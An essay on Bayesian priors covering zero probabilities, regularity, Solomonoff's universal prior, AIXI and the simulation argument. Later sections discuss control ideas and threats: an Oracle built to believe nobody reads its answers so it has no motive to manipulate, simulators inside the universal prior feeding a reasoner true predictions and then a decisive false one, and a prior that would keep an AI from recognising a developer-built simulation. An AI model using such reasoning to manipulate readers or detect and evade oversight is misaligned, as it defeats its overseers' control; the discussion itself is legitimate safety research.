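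It is therefore hard to argue from this result that rationality requires countable additivity. A defender of de Finetti can say that ideal credences need not be computable, and most Bayesians already idealize in that way. But an engineer who wants a program to answer every decidable question about the day of a change has to use a countably additive prior, even if de Finetti is right about rationality.

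## Zero priors, zero posteriors and events given probability zero

The agent that spread its credence over the days as in de Finetti's lottery gave each day of change probability 0, although it had not ruled any of them out. Other agents give a hypothesis probability 0 because they do rule it out. Ordinary conditioning can't raise the probability in either case. If P(H) = 0 and the evidence E has positive probability, then

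P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0

because "H and E" can't be more probable than H.

An agent that gives prior probability 0 to a coin having two heads will still give it 0 after a thousand heads in a row, and will attribute them to luck or a heavy bias. A hypothesis with a positive prior can also fall to 0, if it gives the evidence likelihood 0. An agent that starts with a positive prior for the two-headed coin will rule it out after a single tail, and rightly so unless it misread the toss. Once the agent has conditioned on "the coin landed tails", no later discovery about its eyesight can raise the probability above 0. Conditioning on "the coin looked like tails" would have been safer, because a two-headed coin makes that improbable but not impossible.

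A zero can also come from dividing credence among too many possibilities. This happens with countably additive priors too, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. If an agent spreads its credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, a bias of exactly 0.5 has probability 0. Tossing the coin will concentrate the agent's credence near the true bias, but each exact value keeps probability 0.

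Of these cases, ordinary conditioning can reverse only the one where the posterior tends to zero without reaching it, because that posterior is positive at every stage. After 1,000 green days, the countably additive agent watching the indicator light assigns probability 1/1,002 to a future change. If the light turns red the next day, that probability rises to 1.

### Equal weights on infinitely many inseparable hypotheses

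A program may be running directly on a physical machine, inside an exact emulator, inside an emulator that is itself emulated, and so on. Its depth is the number of emulators it is running inside. If the program gets the same inputs at every depth, no evidence can separate the infinitely many hypotheses about its depth, and it might try to treat them all alike.

No countably additive prior can give every depth the same probability, for the same reason that none fits de Finetti's lottery. The program has to assign some depths more probability than others, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and no evidence will ever correct that choice.

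A merely finitely additive prior can treat the depths alike by giving each of them probability 0. Let C be the class of all these hypotheses. For any record h with positive probability,

P(depth k | h) = P(C | h) × P(depth k | C) = P(C | h) × 0 = 0

The evidence may make the program certain that one of the hypotheses in C is true, but every one of them, including the true one, still has posterior 0. Any finite range of depths also has posterior 0, so the program is certain that its depth is more than a million, which is a strange conclusion to reach by trying to be neutral. *Beyond finite additivity* argues that allowing such lotteries leads to a real inconsistency, but that a rule much weaker than countable additivity is enough to prevent it.

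The zeros don't show that the program treats the depths as equally probable. A program that treated each even depth as twice as probable as each odd one would also have to give every depth probability 0. To express equality, the program needs a conditional probability, such as a probability of 1/2 for depth 3 given that the depth is 3 or 4, but the usual formula for conditional probability gives 0/0 here.

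### When an event of probability zero happens

The same difficulty arises if the agent that gave each day probability 0 sees the light turn red. Suppose this agent gives probability 1/2 to "never changes", 3/8 to a change caused by overheating and 1/8 to a change caused by a loose wire, and believes that the day of the change is independent of its cause. The light turns red on day 8. The agent should presumably now give overheating a probability of 3/4, but applying Bayes' rule requires dividing 0 by 0. For the same reason, the rule doesn't even assign probability 1 to the light having turned red on day 8, given that it did.

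In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, the philosopher Alan Hájek concludes from problems like this that the ratio P(A and B)/P(B) is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability. Halpern notes in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* that strategic reasoning in game theory depends on events of probability 0, since a player may need a plan for a move she was certain her opponent would not make.

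One repair takes conditional probability as basic, as Karl Popper, the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, de Finetti and Dubins all did in somewhat different ways. The agent starts with a number P(A | B) for every event A and every possible event B, including events B of probability 0. Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, gives three rules for these numbers:

- for each possible event G, the numbers P(A | G) obey the ordinary rules of probability;
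- P(G | G) = 1;
- if E implies F and F implies G, then P(E | G) = P(E | F) × P(F | G).

An unconditional probability is then a probability given something certain to be true. By the second rule, the agent is sure that the light turned red on day 8, given that it did. For the cause, let E be "overheating causes a change on day 8", let F be "the light changes on day 8" and let G be certain. The third rule then gives 0 = P(E | F) × 0, which holds whatever P(E | F) is. The rules therefore allow the agent to set P(E | F) to 3/4, but they also allow it to choose 1/4 for day 8 and every other day. Conglomerability would then fail again, because the agent would give overheating a probability of 3/4 if it learned only that a change would come, and 1/4 as soon as it learned the day, whatever day that was.

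*Lexicographic probabilities* give the agent a list of probability functions instead of a single one. Halpern describes an agent that judges by its first hypothesis about how the world works until it observes something that hypothesis gave probability 0, and then turns to the next. The agent watching the light could keep its original function as the first on the list. As a backup, it could add a function that gives a change on day n probability 1/2ⁿ and overheating probability 3/4, whatever the day. When the light turns red on day 8, the agent drops the first function and conditions the second:

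P(overheating | day 8) = (3/4 × 1/256) / (1/256) = 3/4

This backup makes a change on day 1 twice as probable as a change on day 2, although the agent wanted to treat all days alike. Any other backup that gives every day a positive probability must also make a change more probable on some days than on others.

Infinitesimals can treat all days alike. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but less than 1/n for every whole number n. Let N be an infinite number that stands for the number of days. The agent can give a change on any particular day probability 1/(2N), made up of 3/(8N) for overheating and 1/(8N) for a loose wire. The ratio formula then works as usual:

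P(overheating | day 8) = (3/(8N)) / (1/(2N)) = 3/4

The agent still can't learn that the light will never change. After n green days, the posterior of "never changes" is N/(2N − n), which is only infinitesimally greater than 1/2.

Mathematicians often use a fourth method, due to Kolmogorov, which approximates an event of probability 0 by a shrinking sequence of events with positive probability. It works well for the exact bias of a coin, because as the agent considers narrower ranges around 0.5, the probability of heads given that the bias is in the range tends to 1/2. But it fails for the light. The events "the light changes on day 8 or after day n" shrink towards "the light changes on day 8" as n grows, and each has probability 1/2. Given any of them, a change on day 8 has probability 0, so the limit is also 0. It should be 1, because the limit is meant to give the probability of a change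 on day 8 given that the light changes on day 8.

Even where Kolmogorov's method works, the result can depend on which series of events the agent chooses. Stewart and Nielsen (2021), in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, point out that this complicates the case for countable additivity. If conditional probability is basic in de Finetti and Dubins's sense, countably additive functions also fail to be conglomerable, but only for some uncountable lists of possibilities. Kolmogorov's theory avoids these failures, but its conditional probabilities have problems of their own. The sealed envelope example still counts against merely finitely additive agents, but defenders of countable additivity can't claim full conglomerability without accepting Kolmogorov's approach.

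### How much the repairs settle

Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, prove that the three repairs are closely related. They construct infinitesimal probabilities by taking a kind of limit of an event's share in larger and larger finite samples. Each resulting probability function is infinitesimally close to one that takes conditional probability as basic, and vice versa. They also show that these infinitesimal probabilities have a lexicographic ordering, and call the three repairs "in a good sense interchangeable".

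Halpern is more cautious, showing that basic conditional probabilities match a subclass of the lexicographic systems if everything is countably additive, but not otherwise. With infinitely many possibilities, infinitesimals are also more general than the lists he considers. The light is an example, because treating the days equally requires any two days to have probability 1/2 each, given that the change falls on one of them. Basic conditional probabilities and infinitesimals can both do this, but no list of a first probability function, a second and so on can. Brickhill and Horsten avoid the difficulty by allowing levels of infinitesimality that can't be put in such a list.

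Earman thinks none of this helps the agent much. He accepts that basic conditional probabilities let the agent condition on an event it gave probability 0. Krauss and Dubins proved that any finitely additive probability function can be extended in this way. But there are many extensions, and the agent wants to know which to choose. In the example, 3/4 was the right answer only because we had already decided that the day had nothing to do with the cause.

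He adds that the help is temporary. Once the agent has conditioned on "the light turned red on day 8", it has ruled out everything incompatible with that. Suppose it then learns that someone had swapped the logbooks and that the light was green. Its new conditional probabilities don't cover this case, so it has to choose another set. The reply that the agent should never have treated the logbook as certain seems right, but it is advice about how to describe evidence, and the agent could have followed it without any of the repairs.

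### Regularity

An agent could try to avoid the problem by giving every possibility a positive probability. Philosophers call this requirement *regularity*, and its many defenders include Rudolf Carnap, Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek lists several attractions of regularity before arguing that it is untenable. One attraction is that regularity would remove the words "with probability 1" from convergence theorems, because under a regular prior the set of possibilities where convergence fails could have probability 0 only if it were empty.

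John Kemeny and Abner Shimony defended regularity in 1955 with a weaker version of the Dutch book. An agent that gives probability 0 to a change on day 8 should be willing to give away a ticket that pays £1 if the change comes that day. It can't gain by doing this, and it might lose. Earman replies that the possible loss needn't worry the agent, since the agent gives it probability 0.

Huttegger raised a more serious problem against Belot. A real-valued prior can give positive probability to only countably many of the infinite sequences of green and red days, because at most ten mutually exclusive events can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. There are uncountably many sequences, so no real-valued prior over them is regular. Even when the possibilities are countably infinite, a regular prior can't give them all the same probability, as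 the depths of emulation showed.

Lewis appealed to infinitesimals here. Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg had shown in 1969 that infinitesimals make regularity possible for a dart that lands at a random point on a line. Hájek describes an arms race in which defenders of regularity enlarge the set of numbers and critics respond by enlarging the set of possibilities. Alexander Pruss proved that regularity fails whenever there are more possibilities than numbers, so the critics can always win if the numbers are fixed first. Thomas Hofweber replied that the numbers can be chosen to suit each set of possibilities, and he and Ralf Schindler proved that a suitable set of numbers always exists. Hájek objects that this departs far from ordinary probability theory, which fixes the range of values first.

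Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that an endless run of one outcome has probability 0, even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. His argument doesn't depend on how many possibilities there are. Suppose a fair coin decides the colour of the light every day for ever. For the light to be green every day from today, it must be green today and then green every day from tomorrow. "Green every day from today" is therefore half as probable as "green every day from tomorrow". But the two runs differ only in their starting dates, so they should have the same probability, and 0 is the only number, infinitesimals included, that equals half of itself.

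A defender of regularity can deny that the two runs are equally probable. If the light is green every day from today, it is green every day from tomorrow, but not the other way round, so a regular function has to give the first event a lower probability. This reply is consistent, but it makes the probability of an endless run depend on when the run starts. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* makes a similar objection about space. Suppose we mark the points on a spinner's circle that lie 0, 1, 2, 3, … radians from the top. No two of these points coincide. If we turn the pattern by one radian, we get the same points without the first, so a regular function has to give the turned pattern a lower probability. But on a fair spinner, turning a pattern shouldn't change its probability. The paper concludes that physical laws that are the same everywhere could not determine regular chances.

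Others keep real numbers and say that probability 0 was never meant to express impossibility. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, argues that a probability function already distinguishes the impossible event from merely improbable ones, because the impossible event contains no possibilities. The agent can also compare two events of probability 0 directly or through conditional probabilities. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, considers two ways of ranking the events in a lottery over the whole numbers. He shows that if each is rational for some agent, then real-valued credences, even with conditional ones added, can't account for all rational comparisons in the way this approach's defenders propose.

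Regularity also conflicts with ordinary conditioning. As soon as an agent conditions on E, it gives "not E" probability 0, although "not E" was possible. To stay regular, the agent would have to raise E to some probability q below 1 and use Jeffrey's rule:

new P(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E)

This lets the agent change its mind about E later. But the rule uses the same conditional probabilities as before, so it doesn't help with an event that started with probability 0.

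It can also be reasonable to give a possibility probability zero. Hájek's example is the proposition that no thinking thing exists, which could have been true but which no thinker need take seriously. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* he also argues that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action. Regularity seems too strong a requirement to impose on every possibility. Pruss (2021) suggests a more modest aim in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*. He argues that infinite coin sequences and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice, and that a scientist can choose an ordinary prior that is regular enough for the cases that do.

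### Agents that can't believe a fact

A zero prior has surprisingly little effect on an agent with a lot of evidence. In *JFK was not assassinated: prior probability zero events*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an agent that gives probability 0 to the assassination of President Kennedy. If it had been in charge of security in Dallas beforehand, it would have sent the Secret Service home. Just after the shooting, it would think that the films were fake, the witnesses were deluded and the body was a double's.

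At first the agent expects someone to confess to the hoax. When nobody does, it concludes that the conspirators are very thorough and begins to expect that new evidence will also point to an assassination. If it keeps investigating and finds nothing suspicious, even a perfect conspiracy becomes hard to believe. Suppose it initially thought such a conspiracy a billion times more probable than a miracle that killed the president at the moment of the shots, and that each investigation is half as likely to find nothing suspicious if there was a conspiracy as if there was a miracle. After thirty fruitless investigations the two are about equally probable, and after forty the miracle is about a thousand times more probable.

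The agent then believes in a single miracle that left no trace and will never happen again, and its forecasts almost match those of someone who accepts the assassination. Armstrong says the zero prior "has been negated, not in theory but in practice." Unlike the agent watching the light, this agent never has to divide by zero, because the conspiracy and miracle hypotheses gave the evidence positive probability. The agent is most dangerous when it has investigated enough to believe in conspiracies or miracles generally but not enough to settle on just one.

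Armstrong's interest in such agents is practical. Researchers have proposed designing an *Oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, to assign probability 0 to anyone reading its answer. It would then have no reason to write answers meant to influence its readers. But this assignment should affect only the Oracle's beliefs about the future. If it inferred that its readers must already be dead, for example, its answers might be useless.

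Armstrong proposes sending the answer through a process the Oracle can't predict, such as a noisy wire that might destroy it. The Oracle can then believe that the noise will destroy the answer without changing its beliefs about anything earlier. This fails if the Oracle can work out what the noise will do, because it could then infer something about the past from its certainty about the noise. Once someone has read the answer, the Oracle is in the same position as the agent that denies the assassination, and Armstrong suggests resetting it. He warns against trying to control an agent permanently with a false belief, since its expectations will tend to return to normal.

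### Whether to give inseparable hypotheses zero

Armstrong's agent needed a long investigation before its zero stopped affecting its forecasts. No investigation is needed with inseparable hypotheses, because forecasts depend only on the total probability of each class of inseparable hypotheses. An agent could give one member of a class probability 0 and add its share to another's without changing any forecast, and it would have one fewer hypothesis to track. Kukla's recipe produces an observationally equivalent rival to any theory, so the agent could keep adding such hypotheses forever without improving its predictions.

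This is a good reason to give such hypotheses probability zero if the agent only makes forecasts. But two hypotheses can agree about every observation and disagree about what an action achieves. Suppose a ship with a crew of three has permanently lost its radio, and its owners can send a supply capsule but will never learn whether anyone opened it. The owners can never get evidence that separates "the crew is alive" from "the crew is dead". If they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the crew is alive and that the capsule would save all three, sending it saves 0.3 lives on average. If they assign probability 0 to the crew being alive, they will not pay to send it.

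The repairs for conditioning help only a little here. With a lexicographic backup that allowed for survivors, the owners would send the capsule if it were free, but not if it cost anything, because the backup only breaks ties. Hájek defends this kind of tie-breaking with the example of a dart that has probability 0 of landing exactly on the midpoint of a line. An offer of a million dollars if it lands there has an expected value of zero, but he thinks the offer is still better than nothing, since it can't do worse and might do much better.

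An agent can also be wrong that two hypotheses are inseparable. Suppose it gives one of them probability 0, and someone then invents a test whose result is a thousand times more probable under that hypothesis than under its rival. The agent's probability for the hypothesis stays at 0. If it had started at 0.001, the same result would have raised it to about one half. Keeping that small probability would barely have reduced the accuracy of the agent's forecasts before the test.

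But an agent doesn't have to keep every such hypothesis separate. It can give positive probability to a group, such as "some exact emulator is running this program", without dividing that probability among the depths, if no decision depends on the depth. Giving a single hypothesis zero seems harmless only if the hypotheses are inseparable by the definition of the case and no available action would turn out better under one than under another. The case of the stranger's forgotten number meets both conditions, since nobody will ever learn whether it was odd or even and nothing depends on the answer, but the case of the lost crew meets only the first.

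## Setting the odds that evidence leaves open

An agent that gives positive probability to two inseparable hypotheses must also choose the odds between them, and no later evidence will correct a bad choice. One proposed rule favours simpler hypotheses. Another penalises hypotheses that would have fitted almost any experience, and a third counts the observers who would be in the agent's position. Some philosophers use no rule, either because they think reason permits any odds or because they deny that hypotheses with the same predictions are rivals.

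### Shorter programs

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a formula in 1964. His *universal prior* treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints the agent's observations, and gives a program of n bits the weight

2⁻ⁿ

so that each extra bit halves the weight. To see where the formula comes from, imagine feeding a computer random coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the first 100 flips spell out a particular 100-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

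The computer must be a *universal machine*, which can imitate any other computer once given a suitable translation program. An output's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) gives the example of a string of zeros, whose program only has to specify how many there are. For a million zeros, that takes about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead, whereas a million fair coin tosses rarely have a program much shorter than the list of results.

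*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents the universal prior as a compromise between two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham advised keeping only the simplest. The universal prior keeps every program but gives longer ones less weight. If some computable process generates the observations, the prior's forecasts approach that process's probabilities, with probability 1. If the process involves no chance, the number of wrong forecasts is at most a fixed multiple of the process's complexity.

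Suppose that programs A and B will print the same observations for ever, and that A is 100 bits long and B is 120. The prior odds in favour of A are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and no observation will change them.

But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. If the original machine is U, an engineer could build another machine, V, that reads the first bit of its input. If that bit is 1, V runs B, and if it is 0, V runs the remaining bits as a program for U. V can do everything U can, so it is universal too. On V, B takes 1 bit and A takes 101 bits, which makes the odds 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of B.

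Defenders of the universal prior reply that enough evidence will outweigh such differences. According to the *invariance theorem*, switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, however complex the output. If A and B made different predictions, and each observation were twice as probable under A, someone using V would reach even odds after 100 observations and favour A by a million to one after 120. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes this convergence as a standard reply to the worry that the prior depends on the choice of machine. Another standard worry is that no program can compute the universal prior, and defenders reply that programs can approximate it. Neth's dilemma is that the two replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge.

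Convergence doesn't help with the real A and B, because there is no evidence to bring the users of U and V to agreement. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, report that attempts to single out a natural machine have not produced an answer, so we can't simply favor U by calling it natural and V contrived. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether this means that complexity is subjective. For pairs like A and B, the rule seems at least to need a further choice, which nobody knows how to justify.

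A second difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine. Simplicity has a good record as a guide to prediction, but that record consists of cases where people later found out which theory was right, and nobody can ever find that out for inseparable hypotheses. Countable additivity provides a partial answer, because it rules out equal weights for infinitely many programs and so forces an agent to give long ones less weight on the whole. But it doesn't require the agent to prefer A to B. The agent could give B a million times the weight of A and still give very long programs very little weight.

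Rathmanner and Hutter suggest a way to avoid the problem. They say that only predictions matter for making decisions, not the models behind them. This is true for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, but not for the owners of the lost ship.

### Priors that stop an agent from finding out

The choice of machine matters more once an agent acts. The best-known agent that uses the universal prior is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It gives every computable environment a weight, higher for shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. No computer could run it, but theorists use it as a model of ideal intelligence.

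Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has nothing like the invariance theorem. Take any computable policy, however foolish, such as always pressing the left-hand button. Let M be AIXI's ordinary universal mixture of environments. Let D be an environment that behaves exactly as M predicts while the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward for ever after the first departure from it. The *dogmatic prior* combines them:

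½ × D + (ε/2) × M

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment keeps a positive weight, so this is still a universal prior, and it corresponds to some universal machine.

While the agent keeps pressing the left-hand button, D and M give its record the same probability. The posterior probability of D therefore stays at

½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)

With ε at 0.05, the agent is always 95.2 per cent sure that pressing another button would bring zero reward for ever. On a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome, it therefore values another button at no more than 0.048, even if that button would bring the best outcome under M. The agent will keep pressing the left-hand button as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so.

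The agent could tell D from M by pressing another button once, but the prior makes punishment seem too likely for it to try. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the proof to sets of environments that don't contain the mixture M by giving each environment its own twin that punishes disobedience.

In another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the *indifference prior*, AIXI cares only about its first m steps, and the machine that defines the prior reads m extra coin flips at the start of each program. If a flip comes up heads, the machine reverses AIXI's action at the matching step. AIXI can't tell which actions will be reversed, so all its actions look equally good throughout those m steps. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The machine behind the dogmatic prior is less obviously unnatural.

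AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes but not, in general, of actions it never tries. Leike and Hutter mention two remedies: making the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior, or making it optimistic about untried actions. Either could keep the agent from getting stuck on the left-hand button, but neither would help with two hypotheses that no action can separate.

### Agents inside the world they model

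AIXI also doesn't treat itself as part of its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running her. A real AI system, however, runs on hardware in the world it is trying to predict.

Wyeth and Hutter examine joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that uses the universal prior to predict its own actions as well as its observations. Its actions therefore count as evidence, and each one adds weight to the hypotheses that gave it a high probability. As a result, joint AIXI can separate some pairs of hypotheses that AIXI never could, because they agree about the results of every action but disagree about what the agent will do.

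The drawback is that the variant may fail to learn even a very simple environment. In the simplest one Wyeth and Hutter consider, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its own choice back as a reward. A person would notice the pattern within a few turns. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that there are infinite sequences of choices on which the variant fails to learn it, and the probability it gives to the rewards so far tends to 0. No computer program could produce such a sequence, and it is not known whether the agent itself ever would. The failure is partly because the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it learns every environment that doesn't involve chance. Whether rescaling also works for environments that do involve chance is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

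Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give their agents a universal prior over whole universes, each including the agent itself. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two dissimilar agents, because the same code can describe much of both. An agent with this prior therefore expects others to resemble it. If it plays a game against an exact copy of itself, it treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

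Putting the agent inside its hypotheses changes which hypotheses it can separate and gives it new reasons to expect one thing over another, but the agent still needs a reference machine. When two universes agree about everything the agent will see and do, their odds depend on which is shorter to describe on that machine.

### Simulators inside the universal prior

The universal prior includes programs that describe entire universes, some of which may contain intelligent life. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such programs could dominate the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a longer version of the argument with worked examples.

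The scenario starts with a short program for a simple universe that lasts a very long time. Intelligent beings evolve there and realise that reasoners in other universes may be using the universal prior to make important decisions, which the beings would like to influence. The program must also specify where in the universe to read its output. If that place is easy to describe, the beings can find it and control what appears there. They simulate other universes, look for reasoners who use the universal prior, and write out exactly what one of those reasoners observes. The reasoner finds that this program has predicted everything correctly. Then, when the reasoner faces an important decision, the beings write a false prediction that serves their ends.

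The simulators' program competes with an honest one, which describes the physics of the reasoner's universe and then picks out the reasoner's camera from everything else in it. Christiano suggests that this could take more bits than the simulators need. They would imitate only cameras whose owners are about to make an important decision, so they would have far fewer to choose from. Suppose, using invented figures, that the honest program needs 200 bits for the physics and 300 to pick out the camera, while the simulators' program needs 200 bits for their universe, 50 for the place to read the output, and 220 for their choice of whom to imitate. The honest program then needs 500 bits and the simulators' program 470, so the odds favour the simulators by 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to one. Nobody knows the real figures, and a change of 50 bits could reverse the result.

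The simulators' program is a late-change hypothesis, so its first false prediction would rule it out. By then, the reasoner may already have done something irreversible.

One reply is that the simulators' program has to do far more computing than its rival, since it runs a civilisation that runs simulations. A prior that penalised running time as well as length would give it much less weight. A commenter on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) makes the related point that no robot could use the universal prior. It would have to use an approximation, and the argument might not apply to that. The commenter also suspects that the argument will break down when someone tries to state it rigorously.

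Wyeth has become more sympathetic to the argument, though he still has many reservations. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior does not account for the predictor "running on a computer", as he puts it. He thinks anyone concerned with security should expect an opponent to find a way to exploit such an oversight.

Changing the prior might not be enough. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi argues that Christiano's reasoning depends little on the universal prior and can be replaced by a more general argument. If so, a reasoner with a quite different prior could reach the same worrying conclusion just by thinking about who might be simulating it.

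*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field called *metacosmology* to study which simple laws produce intelligent life, what those beings would want and what resources they would have. Kosoy says the results could in principle help engineers build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, though this might be very difficult in practice. Because such a prior would also give every simulation hypothesis zero probability, an AI system using it could never recognise a simulation that its own developers had put it in.

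### Hypotheses that would fit almost anything

The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that our experience is evidence against our being brains in vats. Scientists who controlled everything a brain received could give it any experience they liked, including random flashes and noises. The vat hypothesis has to divide its probability among all of these, so it gives very little to the orderly experience we actually have. The hypothesis that we have bodies in a physical world gives orderly experience a high probability, so our experience favours it over the vat hypothesis.

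Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.9 for the physical world and 0.1 for the vat. Suppose also that the scientists are equally likely to provide any of a million kinds of experience, and that the physical world would certainly produce the orderly kind. The agent's experience turns out to be orderly.

| | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
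| Vat, any experience | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 |

The odds in favour of the physical world have gone from 9 to 1 to 9 million to 1.

A sceptic can respond with a more detailed hypothesis, that the agent is a brain in a vat whose scientists have decided to give it exactly the orderly experience a physical world would. This hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, so the evidence no longer counts against it. Huemer answers that the added detail lowers its prior. The original vat hypothesis had a prior of 0.1 and covered a million possible decisions by the scientists. If those decisions are equally likely, the more detailed hypothesis has a prior of 0.0000001.

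| | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Vat, tailored to orderly experience | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.0000001 |

The odds are again 9 million to 1. The sceptic has moved the penalty from the likelihood to the prior without reducing it.

No evidence can separate the tailored vat from the physical world, however, so the odds of 9 million to 1 now come entirely from how the agent divided the vat hypothesis. Equal shares are hard to defend, because scientists who kept a brain alive would presumably have a purpose, and simulating an ordinary life seems a more likely one than producing random noise. If half of all such scientists would choose an ordinary life, the tailored hypothesis has a prior of 0.05, and the odds are only 18 to 1. An agent would also get 18 to 1 if it sorted experiences into two kinds, orderly and disorderly, and gave each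 an equal share.

Huemer's argument works against a sceptic who says only that some demon or computer might be responsible for everything. That hypothesis predicts nothing in particular, so it should become less probable each time a prediction of ordinary physics comes true. But if the sceptic specifies what the demon wants, the argument needs an independent view about what demons are likely to want.

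### Counting observers

Another rule applies to self-locating belief, when an agent knows what the world contains but not which part of it is the agent. The best-known example is in Elga's paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). Dr Evil is on the Moon, preparing to destroy the Earth, when the Earth's defenders send him a message. They have made an exact duplicate of him, with the same memories and experiences, in a replica of his base. The duplicate is reading the same message, and they will torture him unless he surrenders. Dr Evil can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate. Elga argues that Dr Evil should give each possibility a probability of 1/2 and should therefore surrender.

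When several observers in one world have indistinguishable experiences, Elga's rule is that each should give equal probability to being any of them. He supports it with a case in which researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. Al and his duplicate wake up with the same memories. The coin toss has no bearing on which of them is Al, so "I am Al, and it landed tails" should be nine times as probable as "I am Al, and it landed heads".

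Next, Elga changes the story so that the researchers wake only Al if the coin landed heads and only the duplicate if it landed tails. He thinks whoever wakes up should still give heads a probability of 10 per cent, because waking up is no reason to change one's mind about the coin. That makes "I am the duplicate, and it landed tails" nine times as probable as "I am Al, and it landed heads". So in the original story, if the coin landed tails, the man is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, and the same reasoning works for heads.

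A critic can reject the step about waking up. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that he was Al would give "Al, heads" a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 and "duplicate, tails" a probability of 0.1 × 0.9. These are equal, so when he woke up and learned that one of them was true, he would think heads as likely as tails. Elga finds it absurd that waking up should have this effect. But the man would reply that waking up is evidence for heads, because he has good reason to think he is Al and the researchers wake Al only after heads. Rejecting equal probabilities therefore has an odd consequence, which gives the rule some support but doesn't prove it.

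Müller raises a harder case, in which infinitely many copies are made at different times and each differs very slightly from the one before. A countably additive agent can't give all the copies equal probability, just as it can't for the tickets in de Finetti's lottery. It is also unclear which copies are similar enough to count, because the differences are gradual.

The rule also doesn't set the odds between a world that contains copies and a world that doesn't. It only divides probability among observers in one world.

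### The simulation argument

Nick Bostrom applied this kind of counting to everyone in his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that survive long enough to be able to simulate their ancestors in full detail. Let q be the fraction of those that want to, and N the average number of such simulations that each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

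f = (p × q × N) / (p × q × N + 1)

Bostrom argues that N would be enormous because a mature civilisation would have so much computing power. Suppose N is a million. Even if only 1 per cent of civilisations survive and only 1 per cent of those are interested, p × q × N is 100 and f is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Simulated people would be a minority only if p × q were less than one in a million.

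So at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations reach that stage, almost none of those that do are interested, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. This conclusion follows from arithmetic and an estimate of N. Bostrom then adds a principle of indifference, under which a person who knows that a fraction f of people like her are simulated should assign probability f to being simulated herself.

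Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, worries in a 2022 essay that arguments of this kind undermine their own premises. Our reasons for expecting a very large N come from what we have seen of physics and computers. If we are simulated, we have seen only the physics and computers inside the simulation, which may be nothing like those outside. Accepting the conclusion therefore removes much of the reason to believe the premises.

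Carlsmith also questions how widely the principle of indifference applies. Elga's rule covers only observers whose experiences are indistinguishable, and hardly any simulated people would have experiences that match those of a particular reader of Bostrom's paper so exactly. Bostrom needs to count people whose lives resemble ours more generally, but it's not obvious why someone should divide her probability equally among people whose evidence she knows differs from her own.

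He gives more weight to a version that doesn't rely on forecasts of our own technology. On this version, we should be reluctant to think we are among the rare unsimulated people in a world where nearly everyone like us is simulated. That seems right, and it avoids the first objection. But we still need a prior probability for worlds full of simulations, and we can't get that by counting.

### Letting the agent choose

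Subjective Bayesians such as de Finetti hold that rationality requires only that an agent's probabilities be coherent, so the odds between inseparable hypotheses are up to the agent. An advantage of this view is that it makes the agent's choice explicit, since each of the other rules also depends heavily on a choice of machine, a way of dividing hypotheses or a decision about whom to count.

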